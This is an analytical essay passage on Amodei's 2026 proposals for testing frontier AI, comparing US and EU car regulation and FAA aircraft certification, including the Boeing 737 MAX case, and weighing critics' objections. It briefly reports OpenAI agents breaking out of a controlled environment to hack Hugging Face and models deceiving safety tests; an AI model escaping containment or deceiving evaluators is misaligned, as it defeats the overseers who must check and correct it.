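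Sky TG24 introduced the essay as a set of safety proposals, together with the measures Anthropic was adopting internally. In the American magazine *Newsweek*, Stanton treated it as a story about Congress. His headline mentioned the Democrats' interest in oversight, and he reported that Republicans had done little to restrict AI development and that the White House might still resist a bill. Sky TG24's headline and introduction did not mention these facts, which affect whether the principles will become law.

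### Doubts about motives and about China

Most of this coverage reported what Amodei or Clark had said without taking a position on it. But two days after its news story, Il Post asked in *C'è da fidarsi dell'appello sulla sicurezza delle AI?* (2026) whether people should trust the appeal, and pointed to important economic and competitive interests behind the chief executives' proposal.

This suspicion is more plausible for a slowdown than for the compulsory tests that Amodei wanted in April. Tests cost every large developer money, and a leading company may fail them. If everyone slows down together, the leaders keep their lead and can spend less on racing one another, while smaller companies may lose their chance to catch up. Altman and Musk run competing companies, so their support makes it less likely that Amodei designed the plan to benefit Anthropic alone, but the leading companies could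 still all gain from it. Il Post wrote in its subtitle that such interests were "also" behind the proposal, which allows that the executives may be sincere, and a slowdown could be good policy even if it suited them.

According to a Forbes Italia headline of 11 September, linked from Folk's article, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed the alarm about cybersecurity as a problem created to sell products. Huang had a commercial interest in avoiding a slowdown, because AI developers are among Nvidia's biggest customers and could buy fewer chips.

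The Developpez.com article *Dario Amodei, PDG d'Anthropic, souhaite freiner le développement de l'IA* called competition with China the thorniest dilemma in the plan, since the United States could lose its lead if it paused alone. This is less of a problem for the tests that Amodei asked for in April, because a test delays a safe model only until the test is finished, whereas a slowdown works by delaying all models, including safe ones.

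## How cars and aircraft are regulated

An American carmaker can put a new model on sale without government approval. An aircraft maker needs the FAA to certify a new design first, which can take five to nine years. In the European Union, both cars and aircraft need an authority's approval before they enter service. A German reader could therefore take both of Amodei's examples as calls for approval in advance. To an American reader, only the aircraft example would suggest this, since the car example would suggest a system in which the maker vouches for its own product.

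### Cars in the United States

Congress passed the Vehicle Safety Act in 1966 to reduce road crashes and the deaths and injuries they cause. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which enforces the act, issued its first safety standards the following year. The standards now cover tyres, brake hoses, lamps, seat belts and child seats, among other things. Under the act, each standard must be practicable, meet a safety need and use objective terms. Objective terms help manufacturers and inspectors agree on whether a car passes.

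According to NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026), manufacturers must use "reasonable care" in certifying that their cars meet every standard that applies to them. This is called self-certification, and NHTSA does not issue type approvals or certify any vehicle itself. A manufacturer must also send NHTSA a description of itself and its products within 30 days of starting production, but this only identifies who is making what.

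NHTSA has run its own compliance tests since 1968. In a notice on how it enforces the standards, NHTSA (2020) repeated its long-held position that the official test procedures apply to the agency's tests. A manufacturer can certify a car even if the car's design makes one of those tests impossible. This allows unusual designs, but the agency may then have trouble checking the manufacturer's certification.

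A car that meets every standard can still have a dangerous fault. If the manufacturer or NHTSA finds a safety defect, the manufacturer must notify the owners and provide a remedy, usually free of charge. This duty also applies to equipment that no standard covers, so it can deal with dangers that the rules' writers didn't foresee. A company that conceals a defect from owners or NHTSA faces civil penalties of up to $27,168 for each violation.

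With recalls, people may already be driving the car when the fault is discovered. Society accepts this for cars partly because a defect usually hurts a few people at a time and garages can repair the rest of the vehicles. A recall would be a much weaker remedy for a product that could cause a disaster the first time it failed.

NHTSA's rules also have limits that have little to do with danger. A company that builds no more than 325 replicas of old cars a year can get an exemption from the vehicle safety standards. Racing cars are outside the agency's authority because it regulates only vehicles made mainly for public roads.

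### Cars in the European Union

The European Union requires type approval for vehicles under *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018). Each member state appoints an approval authority, which certifies that a type of vehicle meets the technical requirements. The authority designates laboratories and inspection bodies, called technical services, to carry out the tests. Once a model is approved, other member states generally cannot keep it off their markets.

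The authority approves a car's design once. The manufacturer is then responsible for every car it builds to that design, and it issues a certificate of conformity with each one declaring that the car matches the approved type.

Checks continue after approval. Each country must also have a market surveillance authority, which works independently of the approval authority and tests vehicles already on the market. It must carry out at least one test for every 40,000 new motor vehicles registered in the country the year before, with a minimum of five. A country with two million new registrations would have to run at least 50 tests. The authority can demand access to a vehicle's software and algorithms if it considers this necessary.

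The European Commission also runs its own tests. It may hire a technical service to do them, but not the one that tested the vehicle for its original approval. The Commission examines how well the national approval authorities do their work. If a vehicle breaks the rules or presents a serious risk, the approval authority must review its approval and can withdraw it.

These arrangements combine outside testing with government approval, and they are a closer precedent than American car regulation for the version of Amodei's plan in which government authorises private testers. Such a system also needs a lot of supervision. In the European Union, one set of officials approves vehicles, another checks them afterwards, and the Commission checks the work of both.

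### How an aircraft gets its approval

The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides certification into seven phases. The manufacturer first briefs the agency on the proposed aircraft and applies for two certificates, one for the design and one for production. The two sides then settle the certification basis, the set of rules that the design has to meet. If the aircraft has a feature that the existing rules don't cover properly, the FAA can write special conditions for it. It can also grant an exemption, or accept another safety measure as equivalent.

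Next, the manufacturer drafts a plan for proving compliance with each regulation, whether by test, analysis, inspection or simulation. The FAA decides whether these methods are sound and what results it will accept. Before the official tests start, the manufacturer therefore knows what it has to prove.

While the manufacturer gets its factory ready, the FAA audits the factory's quality controls. The manufacturer then runs ground and flight tests, and FAA staff inspect the prototypes, supervise the flights and check the engineering data. If the design meets all the agreed requirements, the FAA issues a type certificate. To produce the aircraft in quantity, the manufacturer also needs a production certificate, which requires showing that it can build every copy to the approved design.

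Each finished aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate. Someone authorized by the FAA must inspect the aircraft and record the results before issuing the certificate. This is stricter than the European rule for cars, under which the manufacturer itself issues each vehicle's certificate.

The FAA says certifying a new aircraft type usually takes five to nine years, and certifying a changed version of an existing type takes three to five. Siemens, which sells engineering software, writes that certifying Boeing's 787 took eight years and more than 200,000 hours of FAA experts' time, equivalent to about a hundred people working full time for a year. It also puts the cost of certifying a commercial aircraft at $100 million, which is best read as a rough indication because Siemens sells ways to reduce that cost.

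Europe has a similar system. According to *Aircraft certification*, published by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), a new aircraft type needs a certificate before it can enter operation, and the agency has been responsible for certification in the EU since 2003. European and American readers can therefore understand the comparison with aircraft in much the same way, even if they understand the comparison with cars differently.

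The FAA keeps its authority after an aircraft enters service. It can issue an airworthiness directive, which requires operators to inspect or repair an aircraft or change how they fly it, and it can ground a whole fleet. A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents and makes recommendations, but the FAA decides whether to change the rules. This separation matters because a mistake by the FAA, for example in certifying the design, may have contributed to a crash.

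### Delegation to the manufacturer's staff

The FAA's certification service has more than 1,300 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other specialists, who oversee nearly all American civil aircraft, engines and propellers. The agency also delegates some of this work, as federal law allows, to qualified people and organisations, including departments inside the manufacturers. At Boeing, employees called "authorised representatives" act for the FAA in checking whether designs comply with its rules.

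The FAA defends delegation by saying that the agency has used it since the 1920s and that the practice brings in far more technical expertise than the agency has. It also says that it has never allowed companies to certify their own aircraft, and the FAA does issue the type certificate and can refuse it. But the agency may be relying on a finding by someone whose salary and promotion depend on the company that wants the certificate.

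Boeing surveyed its representatives in 2016, while it was seeking approval for the 737 MAX. Of those who replied, 39% perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The figures come from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure report that Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month inquiry. It is the fullest account of what went wrong with the aircraft.

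### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing designed the MAX as a more fuel-efficient version of the 737 that could compete with the Airbus A320neo. Its larger engines, mounted in a different position on the wing, made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS used data from one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. If that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS could force the nose down in normal flight.

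Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move their 737 pilots to the MAX without expensive simulator training. In 2011 it had agreed to cut the price of each MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required such training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so Boeing could have lost nearly $400 million on that contract alone.

In June 2013 Boeing employees decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes of their meeting, presenting it as a new function could mean a "greater certification and training impact". One of the authorised representatives agreed to the plan. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that this person told the FAA.

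In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the outcome "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots will react within four seconds. At least four authorised representatives knew of the result, and the committee found no sign that any of them had reported it to the FAA. Boeing was not required to share it. In 2015 another representative asked whether one failed sensor could trigger MCAS, but Boeing kept the design.

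In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the aircraft's tail at low speed. Hours after managers approved the change, the company asked the FAA to let it remove all mention of MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn about the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. The chief project engineer, who approved the redesign, later said he had not known that MCAS depended on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

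The FAA certified the MAX on 8 March 2017, after about five years. That August, Boeing discovered that a warning meant to tell pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet. It decided, with the consent of an authorised representative, to put off the repair until 2020, and did not tell the FAA or the airlines. Boeing kept delivering aircraft with the faulty warning. The FAA later said that its safety rules did not require the warning, but that Boeing had to supply it because it was part of the approved design.

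On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished sensor to a MAX belonging to Lion Air. On the next flight the sensor gave false readings and MCAS began pushing the nose down. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told the crew to switch off power to the part of the tail that MCAS controlled. They landed safely, but the captain did not record in the maintenance log that they had switched off the power.

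A different crew took off in the same aircraft the next day. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to keep control. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

The FAA issued an emergency directive nine days later. The agency had deleted a reference to MCAS from a draft. In December it estimated that, if Boeing did not repair the software, the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing over 2,900 people. It still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on a fix, and said it did not have the data to justify grounding it.

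On 10 March 2019 a faulty reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa. The aircraft crashed six minutes into the flight and killed all 157 people on board, bringing the total number of passengers and crew killed to 346. China, the European Union and Canada were among those that grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March. The grounding lasted 20 months, according to Shepardson (2021) of Reuters.

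### What failed, and what changed afterwards

Poor maintenance also contributed to the Lion Air crash. Investigators rejected the photographs that the mechanic supplied as proof of the sensor repair, and the FAA later closed the Florida workshop that had rebuilt the part. But a safe design has to allow for maintenance mistakes, and Boeing had let one faulty sensor trigger software that most pilots did not know about.

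One party's staff wrote the committee's report, but the main criticism of the FAA does not depend on it. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, which audits the FAA, examined the case at the request of the transport secretary and several members of Congress. It concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that Boeing's arrangements did not make its authorised representatives independent enough.

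The FAA points out that its own scientists, engineers and test pilots took part in flight tests of the control system, including MCAS. This is compatible with the auditors' finding, because flying an aircraft with working sensors may reveal little about what happens when one fails. The value of advance approval depends on what the regulator knows about the product, and here much of the important information stayed inside the company. An AI agency with the power to block releases would face the same problem if it relied on developers to tell it which results mattered.

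Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in 2020. In *Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Statements on DOT Inspector General's Second Report* (2021), the leaders of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure trace the bipartisan legislation to their inquiry. Under the act, the FAA had 24 experts review Boeing's safety culture, and they made 53 recommendations in February 2024. By then, an Alaska Airlines jet had lost a door plug in flight, which gave the FAA a new reason to demand improvements.

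In 2022 the FAA also ordered manufacturers to investigate and report any interference with employees who work on the agency's behalf, and confirmed that these employees could speak to FAA officials at any time. These measures directly address the silence of Boeing's representatives, although the representatives still work for Boeing. The FAA accepted all 14 of the auditors' recommendations, and the federal website that tracks them lists two as open.

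One of the two is about the rule for changed products. The MAX was the twelfth variant of an aircraft that the FAA had first certified in 1967, so Boeing sought an amendment to the existing certificate. The FAA also excused Boeing from installing a modern system for alerting the crew to faults, partly because of the expense. The auditors wanted the rule to deal better with new technology in old designs. AI developers release new versions much more often than aircraft makers do, and a rule for AI would have to set how much a model can change before it needs a new assessment.

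The FAA is also under pressure to move faster. The aviation magazine Flying reported in *FAA Plans to Streamline Aircraft Certification Process* that the agency wants to modernise its standards so that fewer designs need exemptions and special conditions. The agency says this will save time and money without reducing safety. When the article appeared, Boeing was struggling to certify three long-delayed aircraft, two of them further versions of the MAX.

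### Evidence that the rules save lives

The FAA estimated that there would be 15 more crashes if nobody fixed MCAS for the lifetime of the fleet. The estimate gives some idea of what is at stake when a regulator can order repairs, but it doesn't measure how many lives the grounding saved, because Boeing was already working on a fix. The Department of Transportation OIG called the FAA's historical safety record excellent. That doesn't prove certification is responsible, since pilots, airlines, engineers and accident investigators all contributed to the record.

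With cars, too, a falling death rate cannot by itself show how much a particular standard achieved, because better roads, less drink-driving and faster medical care can also reduce deaths. Wikipedia's article *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* attributes most of the fall in American vehicle death rates in the last third of the twentieth century to NHTSA's initial standards, from 1968 to 1984, and to manufacturers' later voluntary improvements. Regulation should therefore not be credited with the whole fall, although some companies may have made voluntary changes because they expected new rules.

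The article also describes government audits between 2011 and 2021 that found NHTSA largely ineffectual. The 2021 audit criticised it for failing to update standards effectively and for missing investigation deadlines. This is a serious weakness in a system of self-certification, because the public depends on the agency to notice a bad product after it goes on sale. Even so, the early standards may well have saved many lives. A clear requirement can keep working after the agency that wrote it becomes slow, as long as manufacturers comply.

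The case for copying these systems is therefore stronger for some parts than for others. Seat-belt standards and orders to repair known faults prevent deaths in ways that are easy to see. It is harder to tell how many crashes the FAA prevents by reviewing a design for years before approving it, since nobody can observe the accidents that a rejected design would have had.

### Where Amodei's proposal fits

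The plan in Amodei's June essay is closest to aircraft regulation, because the government could stop a release. But while a slow aviation regulator delays the product, the essay does not specify that an AI model must wait for a decision, so a model might be released before the regulator has made one.

Anthropic's framework, which requires no permission before release, is nearer to the American rules for cars, with the addition of an independent evaluator.

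| | Who sets the standards | Who tests | Approval before sale | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cars, United States** | NHTSA | Manufacturer; NHTSA runs its own checks | No | Manufacturer notifies owners and repairs the fault |
| **Cars, European Union** | EU law | Technical services designated by a national authority | Yes, from a national authority | Authorities can withdraw approval or remove the vehicle from the market |
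| **Aircraft, United States** | FAA | Manufacturer, under FAA supervision and with some checks delegated to its staff | Yes, from the FAA | FAA can order repairs or ground the fleet |
| **Amodei's June essay** | Not specified | Government agency or authorised private bodies | Tests compulsory; government can block release | Government can reverse the release |
| **Anthropic's June framework** | Law sets duties; company chooses its tests and safeguards | Company, with review by an independent evaluator | No | Agency can seek fines, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on a released model |

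## The case against an approval agency

Some opponents of Amodei's plan mainly fear that AI models would face long reviews like those for aircraft. David Sacks, a technology investor who was the White House's "AI czar" until March 2026 and still advises President Trump, has raised this objection repeatedly. In August he called the proposed agency "a DMV for AI", comparing it to the state departments of motor vehicles, which register cars, issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues.

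### Queues and the race with China

Sacks argued that an AI regulator would handicap the United States, because models would wait in long queues for testing and approval while Chinese developers would not have to wait. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, quotes these remarks and answers them. In June Sacks had estimated the American lead at only six to nine months, according to Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*.

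On that estimate, a 90-day review would last a third to a half as long as the lead, and a 30-day review a ninth to a sixth as long. But a review delays the release of a finished model while the company's researchers carry on with the next one. If every review takes 30 days, the public gets each model 30 days late, and the delay does not grow from one model to the next.

The delay would grow if the agency fell behind, as Sacks predicts it would. It would also grow if a company could not use its own new model during the review, because developers use their models to help build later ones. The June framework avoids both problems by not making companies wait for approval. Amodei's November principles would let the government block training and internal use, so the objection applies more strongly to them. Much of the objection would be answered by a deadline after which a company could release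 its model if the agency had not decided, but Amodei's June essay does not set one.

Kahn replies that China already has stricter AI laws than the United States on data labelling and on identifying AI-generated content. That is a weak answer to Sacks, since a labelling rule doesn't make a laboratory wait for permission. Kahn's better example is that the United States won the Cold War while strictly regulating how companies made and transported nuclear material. But the government ran the nuclear weapons programme itself and could decide which delays to accept, whereas private companies are building frontier AI.

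Amodei thinks that chips matter more to the American lead over China than a few weeks of testing. In a statement that Anthropic published in July, he wrote that China can't build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, because it makes too few advanced chips of its own. On this view, the United States can test its models without losing its lead as long as it keeps its chips out of China. But he also called chip smuggling "rampant" and conceded that distillation could bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier. His argument supports a short review with a firm deadline, but it would not justify a review that lasted as long as the American lead.

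### Trump's response

The worry about delay had already changed federal policy. Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). Trump said the draft "could've been a blocker" to American AI development (quoted in Koonin, *The White House Unblocks AI Development*, 2026).

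The order President Trump signed on 2 June invites developers to submit their most advanced models for a security review before release. The government has 30 days for the review, down from the 90 first proposed, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The order also disclaims any authority to require licences or advance clearance, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

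Trump used the China argument again on 13 September, the day after Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. When a reporter in Ireland asked whether the industry should slow down or face regulation, Trump said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins". He blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who were raising "things that won't happen". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he acknowledged a need for some regulation but gave no details. *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (CBS News) quotes him as saying the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT".

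Il Post's *Trump non è molto preoccupato per l'intelligenza artificiale* (2026) called the idea of an AI race hazy, because nobody has worked out what winning would mean or whether arriving first brings an advantage. A lead over China also does not stop a criminal from misusing an American model or an American company from losing control of one, although Trump suggested that winning would help deal with the risks.

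He had better grounds for doubting that China would slow down too. Il Post notes that Chinese state media had also rejected the appeal. Garekar (2026) writes in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that China was pursuing its own form of AI governance and that serious cooperation looked unlikely before a major incident. The two governments have since made a small start on cooperation. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. He added that an accord drawn up by the White House had recommended the kind of evaluators he wanted inside AI companies.

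### Leaving safety to companies and the courts

Sacks thought that companies worried about superintelligence could simply decide not to build it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that he accused them of wanting two things from the government in return: a suspension of antitrust law so that they could "form a cartel", and official approval as a substitute for product liability.

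Companies can slow down by themselves, at least briefly. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after its models broke out of a controlled environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. But a long pause lets competitors pull ahead, and if companies agreed to hold back together, they could violate the antitrust law that Sacks refuses to relax. His advice therefore suits a short pause by one company better than the industry-wide slowdown that Amodei wanted. Mandatory testing is less of a problem because a law would require it of every large developer, without any agreement between them.

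Product liability makes manufacturers pay for harm that their defective products cause. The European Union will apply strict liability to standalone software from 9 December 2026, so an injured person will not need to prove that the company was careless. The threat of claims gives companies a reason to test their products, without requiring an official to predict which model is dangerous.

Liability is a poor substitute for agency approval when it comes to the disasters that concern Amodei. A company that contributed to a pandemic could not pay for the damage, so the most it could lose in a lawsuit would be less than the harm it risked. Victims would also have trouble proving that a particular model helped the attacker, or that a model which did what its user asked was defective.

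Liability and testing are compatible. Anthropic proposed in its June framework that complying with the federal rules should not protect a company from claims under state law. If Congress kept that provision, approval would not replace product liability in the way Sacks feared.

### Regulatory capture

Sacks also accuses Amodei of seeking regulatory capture. He says Anthropic uses fear of AI to get strict rules that only it can easily follow, and that these rules would eliminate start-ups and open-weight models. Yann LeCun had made much the same charge in November 2025.

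The dispute intensified in August on *All-In*, a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Gavin Baker, an investor, said that several people he trusted had told him Amodei had said Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Sasha de Marigny, Anthropic's chief communications officer, called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks pointed out that Amodei had not directly addressed the claim. The claim was second-hand, and Baker later thanked another X user for "setting the record straight", but he added that serious people in Silicon Valley believed the story because it fitted Amodei's public message.

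Amodei replied on X on 15 August. He denied that the choice was between concentrating AI in a few hands through regulation and distributing it widely. Courts can seem stuffy and elitist, he wrote, but they protect vulnerable people much better than mob justice does. He argued that fair institutions can spread power in the same way, because everyone has to follow the same process. Sacks said that Amodei thought frontier AI was too powerful to distribute, while he himself thought it was too powerful to centralise.

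Amodei's reply was more concrete about small companies. He said Anthropic tried to propose rules that slow down the leading developers and give smaller ones an advantage. California's SB 53 exempts companies below $500 million, and Anthropic had objected to a lower cut-off in SB 1047. He also wanted the government to test frontier models more rigorously than models some way behind them. If there were a slowdown, Anthropic would prefer that it restrain only the very best models and let everyone else catch up.

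Such exemptions are common. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that American bills often use high thresholds for computation, cost or revenue. These exemptions largely refute the claim that the rules would crush start-ups. By August Anthropic's annual revenue was running at about $65 billion, so a company could earn nearly 1% of that before reaching the framework's $500 million revenue threshold.

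They do less for a company just above the threshold. Suppose compliance costs every covered developer $20 million a year. That would be about 3% of revenue for Larkspur, the imaginary company with $600 million in AI revenue, and about 0.03% for Anthropic. The exemption also ends as a challenger becomes a serious competitor, because a challenger can hardly match the leaders without training large models and spending heavily. Lighter tests for models behind the frontier would help, but only until the challenger caught up.

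How much this matters depends on what else keeps competitors out. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, estimated that producing a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and that five to ten American firms do it. By comparison, $20 million is small. These figures support Amodei's view that AI's need for computation tends to concentrate power, with or without regulation.

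Kahn makes a similar point with restaurants and cars. He cites a quip by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a San Francisco sandwich shop must comply with more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic. Kahn concedes that large chains probably find the rules easier to bear, but notes that the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. He accepts that the car industry is somewhat concentrated, but says regulation is not the main reason.

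The restaurants show only that regulation and competition can coexist in a business that is cheap to enter. Car manufacturing is a closer match to AI because both need a lot of capital, but Kahn offers no evidence for his explanation of why a few companies dominate it. Neither he nor Sacks estimates what compliance would cost an AI company, so it is hard to say more than that the proposed rules would probably add a modest barrier to the much larger one of raising capital.

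Critics on both the left and the right are suspicious of Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In his newsletter, Karpf added that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thought Trump was foolish to say no regulation was needed, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. After the November essay, the conservative Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026) asked who stood to benefit most from Amodei's rules.

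These are good reasons for legislators to check Anthropic's drafts closely, especially on thresholds and on who pays the evaluators. They are not reasons to reject testing, and Karpf and Noah did not reject it. A rule can be good even if a company profits from it, and legislators can write one that the company would not have chosen.

Baker also complained that Amodei's warnings were turning the public against AI and feeding opposition to data centres. Amodei answered that the cause was "a crisis of trust". Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, quotes him as saying that an advertisement promising to cure cancer would not help, and that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer". He also said that ordinary people distrust governments as well as companies, so if he is right, a new agency would have to earn the public's trust too.

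### Open-weight models

In July the Chinese developer of Kimi K3 released an open-weight model that came close to American frontier models at a fraction of the cost. Some American officials reportedly considered banning companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft organised a letter defending open weights. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 companies that signed it, including Nvidia, Amazon and later OpenAI. The signatories argued that closed models are not inherently safe, since attackers can breach them and outsiders may not notice when they fail. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) described Anthropic as the most prominent company not to sign.

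The comparison with cars fits open-weight models poorly because much of car regulation, including recalls, happens after the sale. A developer that has published its weights may not know who has copies, and nobody has to install a safer version. The FAA can ground a fleet, but an AI agency could not shut down copies on private computers around the world, so any effective check would have to come before publication.

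The check would also have to cover what a skilled user could turn the model into. Removing a car's brakes endangers the people near that car, but someone who strips the safeguards from an open-weight model can put the altered version online for everyone.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that stopping American businesses from using them would not make anyone safer, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted every sufficiently capable model, open or closed and from any country, to go through the same mandatory tests. The tests would show whether a given open model was too risky, so legislators would not have to decide about the whole category in advance.

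Applying the same test to open and closed models is fair in form, but it could keep the most capable open models off the market. If an open and a closed model have the same knowledge of biology, the company hosting the closed one can pass the test by adding filters and watching for suspicious users. The developer of the open one cannot rely on either after publication. Under the June framework, an evaluator would take "active safeguards" into account when assessing risk, which favours the closed model. Amodei leaves room for less capable open models, but room for frontier ones depends on researchers finding safeguards that survive publication. He mentions work by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in separable parts as one promising direction.

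The unequal result may be justified if the danger is unequal too. Amodei doubted the signatories' claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worried that a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while producing and distributing a defence would take years. The signatories have a better case in cybersecurity, because defenders can use the same model to find and repair flaws in their own software.

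Foreign developers are a harder problem for Amodei, because an American agency has no power over them. He admitted that testing would have to be global to be effective and would need the Chinese Communist Party's participation. He thought this might be possible, because China also has an interest in preventing biological attacks. Until China takes part, the tests would restrict American open-weight developers most, and users could switch to a Chinese model that had not passed any test.

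### Regulating models or their uses

An older objection is that AI is too general for a regulator to treat as a product. In 2024 Marc Andreessen wrote that "restricting AI means restricting math, software, and chips". Amodei replied that the brain and the whole universe are just mathematics too (Hays, 2024, *The CEO of Anthropic blasts VC Marc Andreessen’s argument*). He was right that this description does not settle whether to regulate AI, because something mathematical can still be harmful.

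Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, make a more careful argument in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet, whose effects depend on how people use them. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from an attempt to steal a password. The best defences are therefore often outside the model, such as email filters that catch the fraud whether a person or an AI wrote it. They argue that governments should regulate harmful uses and make society more resilient, because attempts to keep powerful models away from bad actors are likely to fail.

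This argument is persuasive for most uses of AI. A bank's lending tool and a hospital's diagnostic tool raise different problems, and bank and hospital regulators already know something about them. Amodei's plan is compatible with this, since the testing would cover only four catastrophic risks. Anthropic would also let states regulate other matters, including child safety and consumer protection.

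Anthropic also accepts the case for stronger defences. Besides screening DNA orders, it recommends early-warning systems for new outbreaks, stockpiles of protective equipment and ways to suppress airborne transmission. For cybersecurity, it recommends helping the operators of critical infrastructure and replacing outdated software.

The disagreement is therefore about whether defences and rules on use are enough. A rule against using AI to build a biological weapon would add little, because someone prepared to commit mass murder will not obey it. Defences against a pandemic take years to build. Rules on use are also aimed at people who intend harm, and there may be no such person if a model acts outside its developer's control. Anthropic concedes that plans to make society resilient to that danger are less developed than those for biology and cybersecurity. For these risks, testing the model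 could reveal problems that a rule on use would not prevent.

Car regulation combines the two approaches. NHTSA sets standards for vehicles, while the DMV, which Sacks mocked, licenses drivers. Kahn notes that most people support both licensing drivers and inspecting vehicles. For AI, the equivalent of a driving licence might be a check on who may use a model's most dangerous abilities. Anthropic did something like this when it limited Mythos to selected companies.

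### Whether officials would know enough

The Patriot Post also questioned whether the government could judge AI any better than the people building it. Officials have studied for decades why aircraft crash and what drugs do to patients, but they have no such experience with frontier models. To support its case, the article cited Amodei himself, who had written in September that more intelligent models are better at deceiving tests and that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside them.

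Amodei can reply that an outside assessor can be useful without knowing more than the company. A company may understand its model better than anyone else and still have a financial reason to release it. Boeing knew far more about MCAS than the FAA, and the FAA needed someone to tell it what Boeing's employees had found. Under one option in Anthropic's framework, officials would in any case have to rely on findings from the company and an evaluator.

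That answers the doubt about officials but not the one about the tests. If a model can hide a serious problem from everyone who examines it, private evaluators and the developer will miss it as easily as civil servants. An approval would then give the public more confidence than the evidence justified. The same problem with testing counts against Sacks's preference for leaving safety to the developers, who would be releasing models they could not reliably check.

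## The case that car and aircraft rules would be too weak

When Amodei proposed an FAA for AI in June, he also wrote that the most powerful systems might come to look less like aircraft and "more like weaponizable nuclear materials", which threaten humanity and not just public safety. He thought this could happen "perhaps relatively soon" and might require more aggressive rules, but he did not say which ones. In a footnote, he gave the example of biology, where severe risks may be much harder to manage than cyber risks because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders and a catastrophe could be far worse.

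Regulators of cars and aircraft have learned a great deal from accidents. After the 737 MAX crashes, for example, Congress changed the law on aircraft certification. People died in those accidents, but society survived to apply the lessons. It might not survive an engineered pandemic, or an AI system that its developer could not shut down. Governments already restrict who may hold plutonium, without waiting for someone to misuse it.

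### The September essay

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down enough to align and safeguard their models, and to let outside evaluators confirm that they had done so. This would not mean halting training or technical progress. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well.

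His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, as Anthropic promised to do without waiting for its competitors.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination would need government support because it is legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying them.

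Puel recalls that in January Amodei thought slowing AI was fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI. The second was that in July a large group of OpenAI's agents, programs that can take actions on their own, had broken into the AI company Hugging Face.

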